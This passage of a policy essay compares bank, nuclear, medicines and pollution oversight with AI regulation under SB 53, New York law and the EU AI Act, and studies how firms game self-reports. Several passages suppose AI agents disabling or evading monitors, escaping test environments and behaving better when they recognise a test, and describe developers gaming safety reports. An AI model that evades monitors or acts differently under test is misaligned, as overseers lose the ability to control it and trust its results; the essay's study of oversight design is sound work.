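| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | |

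Failing even one ratio puts a bank in a lower category. A bank with ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5% is undercapitalized because of the last figure, and it must produce a plan to restore its capital. The measures become harsher as capital falls, and regulators generally have to close a critically undercapitalized bank within 90 days.

The rule faced its first serious test after 2007. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the deposit insurance fund money, which the rule was mainly meant to prevent. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% at the 25 banks that failed without triggering the rule. After adjusting for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower at banks that had triggered the rule, a difference too small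 to distinguish from chance.

The main reason is that capital falls late. When a borrower stops paying, the bank first records the loan as overdue. The loan reduces capital only when the bank recognises a loss, which can take many months. At the end of 2007, problem loans were 1% of assets at healthy banks and 3.18% at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010. Many of the banks that later failed still had capital above the limits. Nearly half of the banks that failed after triggering the rule did so within two quarters of becoming undercapitalized, which left little time for a recovery plan. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the banking agencies' inspectors general, also blamed the reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn.

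The same quarterly reports contained better indicators. GAO built a model from measures such as problem loans, earnings and reliance on unstable funding. In early 2008, it gave banks that later failed without triggering the rule an average 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

The regulators had noticed the trouble too. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But regulators often waited to act, even though they had the legal power to act earlier. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure, compared with about 22% of banks that failed later.

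These results may understate the rule's benefits. Banks often hold extra capital to stay above the limits, and a bank that survived for that reason doesn't appear among the failures. Regulators told GAO that the 90-day deadline also helped them close banks despite pressure to wait, and gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank and bid more for it. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers that respond sooner than capital does. An earlier trigger would also flag more healthy banks, and each false alarm costs the bank and its regulator money.

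### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on March 10, 2023. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. They withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day.

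Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of warning before it failed, but the Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged in its review that they "failed to take forceful enough action". According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings (formal notices that it must fix a problem) when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's published list shows that 12 of the 31 required immediate attention and that the oldest dated from June 2019.

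The list also shows that a count of findings can seriously mislead. Someone who saw only the total would have known that the bank was badly run, but not that rising interest rates could destroy it. At least a dozen findings concerned computer systems and data security, while only one, issued in November 2022, concerned the bank's modelling of interest-rate risk. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in this area in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations but had raised them only as advice.

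Ratings changed slowly as well. Supervisors rated the bank's liquidity as strong in May 2021, then issued six findings about liquidity that November. Staff wondered whether it was reasonable to change a rating so soon after confirming it as satisfactory in July. The first downgrade of any kind since 2017 came in August 2022. Supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement committing the bank to fixing its management and risk controls, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

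Staff interviewed for the review described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, though no written policy required this. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. Supervisors in San Francisco also usually sought agreement from staff in Washington before changing a rating, so each decision could be delayed at more points.

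Supervisors should have paid more attention to two of the bank's own numbers. A common measure of stable funding, the ratio of core deposits to total assets, made the bank look safe because it counted large uninsured accounts as stable. And from July 2022, the bank repeatedly failed its internal test of whether it could meet heavy withdrawals. According to the review, this violated a Federal Reserve regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate correction. The supervisors instead treated the shortfall as an "operational" matter, and nothing forced anyone to treat it as serious.

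Prompt corrective action was no help. In August 2022, supervisors gave the bank's capital the highest available rating.

The Federal Reserve investigated itself, though it used staff who hadn't supervised the bank directly. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that the reviewers had the benefit of hindsight and that they had less than seven weeks to do the work. Their emphasis on a less assertive style of supervision is also disputable, because 31 findings could equally suggest that supervisors were assertive about the wrong things. But the delay was not unusual. The Federal Reserve cites a 2011 inspector general's review of 35 smaller bank failures, which found that many examiners had identified the key risks but had not acted on them in time.

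It is unclear whether a tougher supervisor would have saved the bank. By late 2022, the bank could get rid of its long-term securities only by selling them at a loss. An order to sell them in 2021, before interest rates rose, would have cost the bank much less.

### Nuclear reactors and the colour green

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaves less to discretion. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, introduced in 2000, plant owners report performance indicators every quarter. Each indicator is green, white, yellow or red, in order of rising concern, based on thresholds the NRC set in advance.

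One indicator counts *scrams*, which are sudden shutdowns of the reactor. The owner adds up the unplanned scrams over the past four quarters, divides by the hours the reactor ran and multiplies by 7,000. A result of up to 3 is green, above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red. A reactor with three unplanned scrams in 8,000 hours scores 2.6, which is green, and a fourth would raise its score to 3.5, which is white.

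NRC inspectors colour their own findings on the same scale. A table called the *action matrix* then combines the two and sets out the response:

- If everything is green, the plant gets only the routine inspections.
- A white result brings an extra inspection, to check that the owner has found the cause and fixed it.
- A yellow result brings a broader inspection and involves more senior officials.
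- A red result, or repeated serious problems, brings a large inspection of how the whole plant is run.
- If the NRC judges performance unacceptable, the plant may not operate.

An official who wants to inspect a plant rated white doesn't have to persuade anyone that the evidence is sufficient. The owner also can't complain of being singled out, because the same number has the same consequence at every plant. At Silicon Valley Bank, those arguments took up the time in which supervisors could have acted.

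The usual criticism is that in most quarters nearly all American reactors report green on every indicator, so the reports rarely change anything and don't help officials tell an excellent plant from one that is slowly getting worse. This could mean that the plants are well run. The NRC based many of the limits on how plants performed in the 1990s, when it wanted to pick out the worst. The industry has since had fewer unplanned shutdowns, so a limit that once separated the weakest plants from the rest may now be one that nearly every plant meets.

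A more worrying explanation is that the indicators measure the wrong things. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressurised water. The quarterly indicators had given no useful warning because none measured corrosion of the lid, and the plant's coolant leak rate, though higher than before, was still within its limit. Inspectors and plant staff had seen other clues, such as rust-coloured deposits, but had not understood what they meant.

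An AI regulator that chose its indicators today would face the same difficulty. Suppose it asked developers what share of harmful requests their models refuse, and every developer reported 99%. Officials would learn almost nothing about whether an agent evades its monitor during ordinary research work.

### Medicines and the compulsory verdict

European medicines law relies much less on numerical limits. Companies must send regulators a *periodic safety update report*, which reassesses whether a medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks. The report covers new evidence from trials, reports of side effects, and estimates of how many people have taken the medicine. Unless regulators set a different schedule for a particular substance, it is due every six months for the first two years on the market, yearly for the next two, and every three years after that. Reports become less frequent as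 experience with a medicine accumulates, but AI developers replace their models before people have had time to become familiar with them.

For most substances sold in more than one EU country, a single assessor examines the reports from all the companies involved. The assessor has 60 days to write an assessment, the companies and other regulators have 30 days to comment, and the assessor then has 15 days to revise it. A safety committee at the European Medicines Agency then recommends whether to keep, change, suspend or revoke the licence. The whole process takes about four months.

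According to the agency's yearly figures, roughly one assessment in five leads to a change in the product information, such as a new warning or a newly listed side effect. Assessments rarely lead to suspensions or revocations. One in five is a high rate for a routine report, and far higher than the rate at which the reactor indicators lead to changes.

But a changed drug label doesn't prove that the report protected anybody. The company may have proposed the change, or regulators may already have known about the side effect from individual case reports, which arrive much faster. Doctors may never read the new warning. Regulators also usually handle the most serious safety questions through separate urgent reviews instead of waiting for the next periodic report.

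For AI oversight, the most useful feature is that every assessment ends in a recommendation. The committee can decide to change nothing, but it has to say so, and its recommendation is on record if the drug later turns out to be dangerous. A bank supervisor, by contrast, could leave a problem on a watch list for 631 days without making a decision.

### Why having the power was not enough

Bank regulators had ample legal power over the banks on their watch lists, as the Federal Reserve did over Silicon Valley Bank, but they often lacked a reason to use it on any particular day. Acting early starts an immediate dispute with a firm that still looks healthy, while the harm from waiting is uncertain and may fall on someone else. A rule set in advance, such as a capital ratio, a colour rating or a deadline for a verdict, makes action depend less on the official's courage.

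A rule that requires action when a reported number crosses a threshold works only if the number changes before harm occurs. State AI laws mostly use lagging measures, since most reportable incidents involve actual harm. Bank capital is also a lagging measure because it falls only after loans have gone bad. A leading measure would be closer to how well a developer's safeguards work. For example, a developer could plant forbidden actions among its agents' ordinary work and report the share its monitors caught. A law could then require an outside test within 30 days of any result below 95%. These figures are invented, and no current AI law contains such a rule.

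A numerical rule would also need regular revision, because the planted actions would become easier to recognise and models would misbehave in new ways. The European medicines system avoids much of this revision by having experts judge every report, but it needs enough experts to do so. An AI regulator could use both methods, issuing a written verdict on each summary and attaching automatic consequences to the few measures it trusts.

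### What AI regulators could do about a worrying report

Suppose a developer reports in its quarterly summary that internal agents disabled a monitoring system twice, that nobody was hurt, and that it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The regulator's options differ sharply between jurisdictions.

| Power | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand further documents | Not given to the office that receives the summary | Could possibly be added through rules | Yes |
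| Test the model itself | No | No | Yes |
| Require stronger safeguards | No | No | Yes, after an evaluation raises serious concern |
| Take a model off the market | No | No | Yes |
| Seek or impose a fine | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court | Commission |

California's emergency office couldn't demand an explanation or order a test. It also couldn't make the company switch the agents off, though a proposed shutdown authority would change that. If the summary was honest, any lawsuit by the Attorney General would depend on the company's own framework. The state would have a case if the company had promised in its framework to suspend agents after such an event but kept them running. Without that promise, honestly reporting an alarming risk would probably not be a violation.

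In practice, the developer sets its own thresholds and can change them, unlike a bank, which can't change the rule under which regulators close it when its capital falls to 2%. SB 53 lets a large developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

New York's office starts from much the same position, but its power to write rules might help. It could require a standard set of figures in each summary, which would at least let officials see a trend. Its rules probably could not force a developer to act on a bad figure, because the statute is mainly about disclosure. Developers need a disclosure statement to operate, but that requirement gives the office no obvious way to stop a company over safety.

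Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities often will not know which details they need until after a serious event, and will then need investigative powers to get them. For the Hugging Face breach, they list questions such as how hard the test environment was to escape and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. They also doubt that states have the expertise or political legitimacy to handle matters of national security, so stronger state powers alone might not satisfy them.

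The European Commission could do much more with the same facts. If the developer's documents aren't sufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. Their access may include the source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk.

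The Commission has discretion over these powers at every stage. The AI Act sets no test score or number of failures at which the Commission must open an evaluation, and no deadline for deciding on a model report. Officials who hesitate would be in much the same position as the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, who had plenty of authority but no deadline for using it. The Commission also has to weigh the risk of a political dispute, since most of the developers concerned are American.

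Its strongest remedy, withdrawing a model from the European market, may not solve the problem in the example either. The developer would lose customers but might still run the same model for its own researchers in California.

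## How do firms game their reports?

When a reported number has consequences, a firm can gain, often lawfully, by improving only the number. For example, if a fourth unplanned shutdown would turn a reactor's indicator white, the owner has a reason to run the plant more carefully, which is the purpose of the rule, but also a reason to claim that the fourth shutdown was planned.

Researchers have documented five kinds of gaming in other industries, usually by using data that the reporting firm didn't control, such as satellite images or insurance claims. There is much less evidence of gaming in AI. The few recorded cases come mostly from public leaderboards and voluntary safety documents, and other claims are conjecture.

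### Nudging a figure over a line

A company heading for a $1 million loss can report a $1 million profit instead by putting off a $2 million advertising campaign until the next financial year. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, looked for signs of such decisions by counting the companies in each narrow band of earnings. Without gaming, the count should change smoothly from one band to the next. They found unusually few companies with small losses and unusually many with small profits.

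*Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses* (Santana and Sarquis, 2021) repeated the test on 38,388 companies in 116 countries between 1996 and 2017. Far more of them reported a profit of up to 0.5% of assets than a loss of the same size. Burgstahler and Dichev had also found that companies avoid reporting a small fall in earnings, but the larger sample did not consistently show this.

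Managers admit that they have a motive to manage the earnings they report. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. They found that 78% would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth, and that firms would sacrifice value to meet a short-term target because the market reacts severely to a miss.

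The gap at zero doesn't show how companies turned a loss into a profit, and some researchers doubted that gaming caused it. *Why Are Earnings Kinky?* (Dechow, Richardson and Tuna, 2003) tested whether companies with small profits had made unusually generous accounting estimates. They had, but so had companies with small losses, so generous estimates could not explain the gap. The gap might instead exist because staff work harder when a profit is within reach, or because stock exchanges prefer to list profitable companies. Other critics argued that the gap came from how researchers adjusted for company size and chose their samples. In response, *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* (Burgstahler and Chuk, 2015) argues that these critics hid a real gap by using earnings bands of equal width for tiny and huge companies.

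Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the gap at zero earnings vanished in the United States soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. This is the better evidence for gaming, because a new law on corporate accounts would not normally remove a statistical artefact. In Europe, Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024) found that the gap persisted after the EU passed its own audit reform in 2006.

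American managers may just have switched to a different threshold, though. Dechow and colleagues found that the gap at zero was shrinking while a similar gap at analysts' forecasts grew, even before the law could have had much effect.

An AI developer could influence a result by choosing the test or scoring method after seeing how the model did. Suppose a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards if a model solves at least 9 of 20 dangerous tasks, and the model's true success rate on such tasks is 50%. It will score 8 or lower on about one run in four. If staff run the test five times and report only the lowest score, the reported score will fall below the threshold about 77% of the time.

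AI developers have been able to report selectively on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Its rules let a company publish only its best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) identified 27 model versions that Meta tested privately there before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard measures popularity, however, and there is no public record of a developer selectively reporting safety results to a regulator in this way.

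### Dressing up for the reporting date

Some figures describe a single day, usually the last day of the quarter, and a firm can make them look better just for that day. The investment bank Lehman Brothers did this before its collapse in September 2008, using transactions it called Repo 105. In a *repo*, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later. This is effectively a loan, so the bank normally keeps the securities on its books, along with the debt. Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash and recorded the deal as a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the quarter ended, then borrowed again a few days later to buy the securities back.

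Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that the bank had taken about $50 billion off its balance sheet in this way at the end of May 2008. Lehman told investors that its net assets were 12.1 times its capital. Without the repos, the figure would have been 13.9.

Lehman was an extreme case of a common practice. In *Regulatory Arbitrage in the Repo Market* (2015), Benjamin Munyan found that foreign banks, mainly European ones, withdrew about $170 billion from one American repo market at the end of each quarter and returned soon afterwards. Their home regulators looked at their borrowing on the last day of the quarter. American banks had to report a daily average, so they had much less to gain from reducing their borrowing on the final day.

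An AI developer could do this quite easily, although no such case is publicly known. In the last week of a quarter, it could restrict what its internal agents may access, switch on an extra monitor, assess the risk, and then undo the changes. Lehman had to find someone to take $50 billion of securities, whereas the developer would only have to change some settings. If a monitor ran for the last nine days of a 90-day quarter, a developer could truthfully report that the monitor was running on the final day. A quarterly average would show that it ran 10% of the time.

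### Understating risk with the firm's own model

Large banks have used their own models to work out how much capital they need against trading losses. The main output is *value at risk*, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators scale the one-day figure up to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of ten, then multiply the result by at least three. A bank that reports a one-day value at risk of $50 million needs about $474 million of capital. If it reports $40 million instead, it needs about $95 million less.

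Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, checked these figures against the banks' later losses. They collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013, and counted the days on which a bank lost more than its reported value at risk. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate model should produce 0.63 such breaches on average. A bank that takes more risk should also report a higher figure, so the expected number of breaches is the same for cautious and reckless banks, and the count can distinguish banks that hide risk from those that only take more of it.

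Banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter overall, but the average rose from 0.09 in 2002–06 to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–09. Banks that were short of capital had the most breaches. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter.

Weak banks might have had bad models that failed in the crisis, so Begley and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter. They also compared banks on either side of a threshold in the international rules. A bank with up to four breaches in a year is in the green zone, while a fifth breach brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank with four breaches therefore has more reason to avoid another than a bank with five, which already faces much of the penalty. Banks just past the threshold had almost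 five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just short of it. The quality of a bank's model seems unlikely to change so abruptly at that point. Still, the study covered only 16 banks and most of the breaches came in one crisis, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact ratio.

A study of syndicated loans supports the same conclusion. Banks in a syndicate lend to the same borrower, so their estimates of the risk ought to be similar. But *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the banks with less capital reported lower risk.

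AI developers have even more freedom than the banks had, because regulators at least set the banks' 1-in-100 standard. Under SB 53, a large developer sets its own danger thresholds and decides how much it can modify a model before it must publish a new release report (text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, 2025).

Developers have revised their standards at convenient moments. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to that model, so that the standard no longer covered theft by some sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published the change, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it was a sensible correction to a standard that nobody had yet tried to meet or a way to avoid missing the old one.

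A bank can check its risk model against its daily trading losses, but an AI developer has no comparable record for catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per quarter, and the true figure is 1 in 100. Five years would still pass without a catastrophe about 82% of the time, and the developer's estimate would look accurate.

### Behaving well only while measured

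The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges whether counties meet its limits on fine particles in the air. Daily measurement costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, so the EPA lets many sites measure every sixth day, on a calendar it publishes in advance.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on days when monitors ran, once every six days, with the air on the five days in between. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Weekly patterns in traffic and factory activity can't explain the gap, because a six-day schedule falls on a different day of the week each time. The gap disappeared after a site's monitor was retired, and there was none at sites that measured every day.

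The average understates the problem, because the gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit and almost zero when its air had been good. For example, a county with 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre on ordinary days would exceed a long-run average limit of 15. A 7% cut on monitored days would lower its official figure to 14.4, so it would pass even though its true average was 15.3.

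Counties face the penalties, and local governments seem to have helped arrange the pollution cuts on monitored days. Zou found that officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask people to pollute less, on those days. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common in places with many makers of wood products. That industry pollutes heavily and often runs below full capacity, so it can slow down for a day.

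The closest AI counterpart is testing a different version of a model from the one in use. Meta did this in April 2025, when it advertised Llama 4 Maverick's second place on Chatbot Arena. Meta mentioned in its announcement that the ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

In a safety report, which version of the model is tested could matter more. A test with safeguards on shows how the product behaves, and a test with them off shows what the underlying model can do. A developer that uses the model internally with few safeguards could report only the more reassuring test, the one with safeguards on. One of the open questions Arnold and Llerena list about the Hugging Face breach is how far the models differed from the public versions in their safeguards and in what they were able to use. Some models may also behave better when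 they recognise a test, without anyone at the company intending it.

### Narrowing what counts

American employers must keep a log of work injuries that need more than first aid. The rules count stitches as medical treatment, but adhesive strips that hold a cut closed as first aid, so an employer who persuades a doctor to use strips can keep the injury off the log. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed occupational health practitioners in 2009, more than a third said they had been pressured to give workers too little treatment in order to hide or play down an injury.

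Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) measured underreporting at 38 construction companies by comparing their injury logs with claims under a shared insurance scheme. Companies whose workers thought safety was a low priority left 81% of eligible injuries off their logs, compared with 47% at companies with a better safety climate. Some of these omissions were probably due to confusion about the rules or to workers not reporting their injuries. But the least safe companies left out the largest share, much as the weakest banks understated their risk the most, so the logs made safer and less safe companies look more alike than they were.

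Developers of self-driving cars have also had some choice over which events to count, and AI companies have made similar arguments about which releases need a report. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch, a news site, that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. A few weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one and said the release was experimental. No law required either document at the time, but both models were in public use while outsiders waited for safety information. In both cases, the company itself had decided how to classify the model.

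Vague wording can also hide problems in a confidential summary. If a developer's agents switched off a monitor twice and its summary mentioned "minor control issues, since resolved", that statement would be hard to prove false in court. Only the state can read the summaries, so outsiders don't know whether any developer has written such a sentence.

### Why a developer might assess less

Because the state laws ask only for a summary of "any assessment", a developer that assesses less has less to report.

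A made-up example shows how this could change a decision. Suppose a thorough assessment costs a developer 1 unit and has a 20% chance of finding a serious problem, which the developer can then fix at a saving of 10. The expected saving is 2, so the assessment is worth doing. Now suppose the developer must tell the state about any problem it finds, and expects this to cost it 6 in delays, legal risk and awkward questions. A discovery is now worth only 4, and the expected saving falls to 0.8, less than the assessment costs. The developer skips the assessment, so neither it nor the state learns about the problem. Any reporting cost above 5 would change the decision. Closer scrutiny of the summaries would raise that cost, so a stricter regulator could receive less information.

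A developer can also carry out every assessment but do it less thoroughly. If agents misbehave in one session out of 200, a developer that reviews 1,000 sessions will almost certainly find a case, but one that reviews 100 has about a 61% chance of finding none. It could then truthfully report that it had checked and found no misbehavior.

The best evidence that people avoid measuring what they would have to report comes from air pollution. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) asked whether local governments switch off their monitors when they expect bad air. They used the governments' own pollution alerts to identify those days. They first examined a Jersey City monitor that had come under suspicion during a 2013 traffic jam, and found that it took 33% fewer samples on alert days. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and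 found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The gaming was therefore far from universal, and companies may not behave like local governments.

There is no public evidence that a developer has cut back its assessments because of SB 53. Developers have their own reasons to test, since an agent that escapes its controls can harm the company before anyone else, and most have promised assessments in their frameworks. The incentive to test less probably affects mainly optional tests, such as an extra one proposed late in the quarter.

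Lawmakers could remove most of this problem by requiring the assessment and setting its minimum contents. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for investigating thoroughly. But there are only about half a dozen large developers, so an official could often guess which company a report described.

The EPA's Acid Rain Program, which regulated power plants, offers another remedy. Zou told *Resources* that when a plant had too many missing readings, the agency filled the gaps with the highest recent values, and that plants rarely let their monitors lapse. An AI regulator could similarly assume the worst when information is missing, as buyers do with the silent apple seller, and treat a model without a recent assessment as if it had crossed the developer's own danger threshold.

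### Would anyone notice?

Some people will reply that gaming is harder in a small industry under constant public attention. If six developers file every quarter, an official can compare each summary line by line with the previous one, which the SEC could not do with 14,600 annual reports. Thousands of researchers, customers and rivals also examine what frontier developers publish. According to Arnold and Llerena, academics, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors were analysing the public facts within days of the Hugging Face breach.

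This reply is fairly convincing for release reports. Outsiders soon noticed that the downloadable Llama 4 differed from the one on the leaderboard, and journalists asked about the missing system cards within weeks. A developer can redact a published document to protect trade secrets or security, but the law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires it to describe and justify what it removed and to keep the full version for five years.

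It is much less convincing for the quarterly summaries. People could check Llama 4 because Meta had released it, but they can't try a model that a company uses only internally. Some of the methods that exposed gaming elsewhere also won't work with so few filers. Burgstahler and Dichev needed thousands of companies to see that unusually few reported small losses, and 24 summaries a year are too few to reveal such a pattern.

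The line-by-line comparison also depends on what the developer chose to include in the first summary. If the March summary gives the result of a sabotage test and the June summary omits it, a careful official will ask why. But if the March summary never mentioned the test, the official cannot tell that anything is missing.

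## What makes a firm report truthfully?

Suppose a developer finds a serious problem in a model it uses internally and expects an honest report to cost it $10 million in delays. Economists treat its choice as a gamble. Hiding the problem saves the developer *G*, here $10 million, but there is a probability *p* that the state finds out and can prove it, and then the developer pays a penalty *F*. A developer that cares only about money and doesn't mind risk hides the problem whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *F*.

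Hiding the problem would save the developer $10 million, and California's fine is at most $1 million, so the fine alone would not deter it even if detection were certain. The European maximum is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, so disclosing the problem becomes cheaper than hiding it once the chance of being caught passes about 1.7%. The table gives the break-even chance of detection for two disclosure costs.

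| Law | Maximum penalty | Disclosure costs $10 million | Disclosure costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | Never | Never |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | Never | Never |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), summary withheld for 90 days | $90 million | 11% | Never |
| EU, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 1.7% | 17% |

The last column may be more realistic. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so delaying a launch by a month could easily cost it more than $100 million.

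The fine a company should expect is also likely to be below the maximum. If the European Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the 1.7% in the table would become 17%. *p* is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of proof, so a company runs almost no risk of a fine for a vague summary if officials suspect it is false but can't prove it.

Losses outside the statute also discourage companies from hiding problems. If a cover-up would cost the company $500 million in lost customers and lawsuits if discovered, hiding the problem in California would stop being profitable once the chance of detection reached about 2%. Nearly all of that deterrence comes from customers and courts, and confidentiality makes them less likely to learn of the problem. The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but a manager whose bonus depends on a launch date may hide something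 that the shareholders would rather disclose.

### A discount for honesty

A regulator can also encourage truthful reporting by setting a lower sanction for firms that report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models a party that has done something harmful and can either report itself and pay a fixed sanction or stay silent and risk a larger one. The party reports if the sanction for reporting is no higher than the chance of detection multiplied by the sanction for being caught.

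Suppose 40 of 100 factories break a pollution limit. The regulator inspects each factory with a probability of 10% and fines violators $10 million, so on average it makes ten inspections and catches four violators. It then lowers the fine to $1 million for any factory that reports its own violation. A violator expects to lose $1 million either way, so breaking the limit is no more attractive than before. Kaplow and Shavell assume that a party tells the truth when the two costs are equal, so all 40 violators report themselves. The regulator then has 60 factories to inspect at the same 10% probability, which takes six inspections on average instead of ten.

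The regulator also punishes 40 factories instead of four. Malik, who independently modelled self-reporting for polluters in work published in 1993, stressed that the regulator audits less but punishes more often, so self-reporting saves money only if punishment is cheap.

A regulator that relies on self-reporting still has to make some inspections. If firms had no chance of being caught, they would report a violation only if the sanction for reporting it were zero. Kaplow and Shavell found that the best scheme always includes some inspection, even when inspections cost so much that a regulator without self-reporting would do better not to inspect at all.

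The American state laws balance this bargain poorly, because disclosing a risk can harm a developer far more than the small and unlikely fine for hiding it. A regulator could reduce that harm, for instance by promising to answer within two weeks, or not to use a voluntary disclosure as evidence in a lawsuit. But with fines capped at $1 million, disclosure would have to do almost no harm before the fine made any difference. Kaplow and Shavell also assume that a party knows what it has done, whereas a developer can choose not to look for risks.

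### What Norwegian firms left out

Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, measured how much firms leave out when they report on themselves. He helped Norway's environmental agency set up an experiment on about 2,000 firms that imported goods such as toys, electronics and building products from Asia. Before 2007, the agency had hardly enforced the limits on hazardous substances in those goods.

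The agency randomly assigned firms to one of two kinds of audit. In one, an official visited and filled in a form about the firm's products, waste and knowledge of the rules. In the other, the firm filled in the same form and mailed it in. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have broken the rules equally often. Across 534 audits between 2008 and 2010, officials found violations at 54% of the firms they visited, but self-audits revealed violations at only 30%. Self-audits therefore missed about 44% of the violators that a visit would have caught.

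Some of these firms probably misunderstood the rules rather than lied, and Telle couldn't tell how serious the missed violations were. AI developers employ lawyers who know what the law requires, so the 44% figure itself doesn't apply to them. But the Norwegian firms at least had to answer set questions and knew that an official might visit, while California's quarterly summary has neither set questions nor readers with the power to visit.

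Telle also tested a threat. Before the audits began, the agency sent a random group of firms a letter announcing that audits would become much more frequent. The letter had no effect on compliance. Telle attributes this to the agency's usual response to a first violation, which was a warning and a deadline, so firms had no penalty to fear from a higher chance of detection. That fits the formula, since doubling *p* makes little difference when *F* is close to zero. However, he had no data on whether the firms believed the letter.

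An actual audit did change behaviour. Among firms that the agency had audited the year before, 26% were in violation, compared with 41% of other firms. A visit cut the later violation rate by 28 percentage points and a self-audit by 12. The self-audit result is some of the better evidence that filling in a report can itself improve conduct, perhaps because it makes a firm learn the rules. However, most of the later checks were also self-audits, so some firms may only have learned which answers caused no trouble.

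### Auditors who could afford to tell the truth

If the regulator can't visit every firm, it can require each one to hire an outside auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat did so in 1996 for factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited each factory three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards looked strict, since audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

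But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution could lose the client, and one who made up the readings saved the cost of taking them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, though a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. The board assumed the reports were unreliable and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board didn't follow up on them.

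Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, about half the plants kept the old system. The other half got a package of four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
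2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

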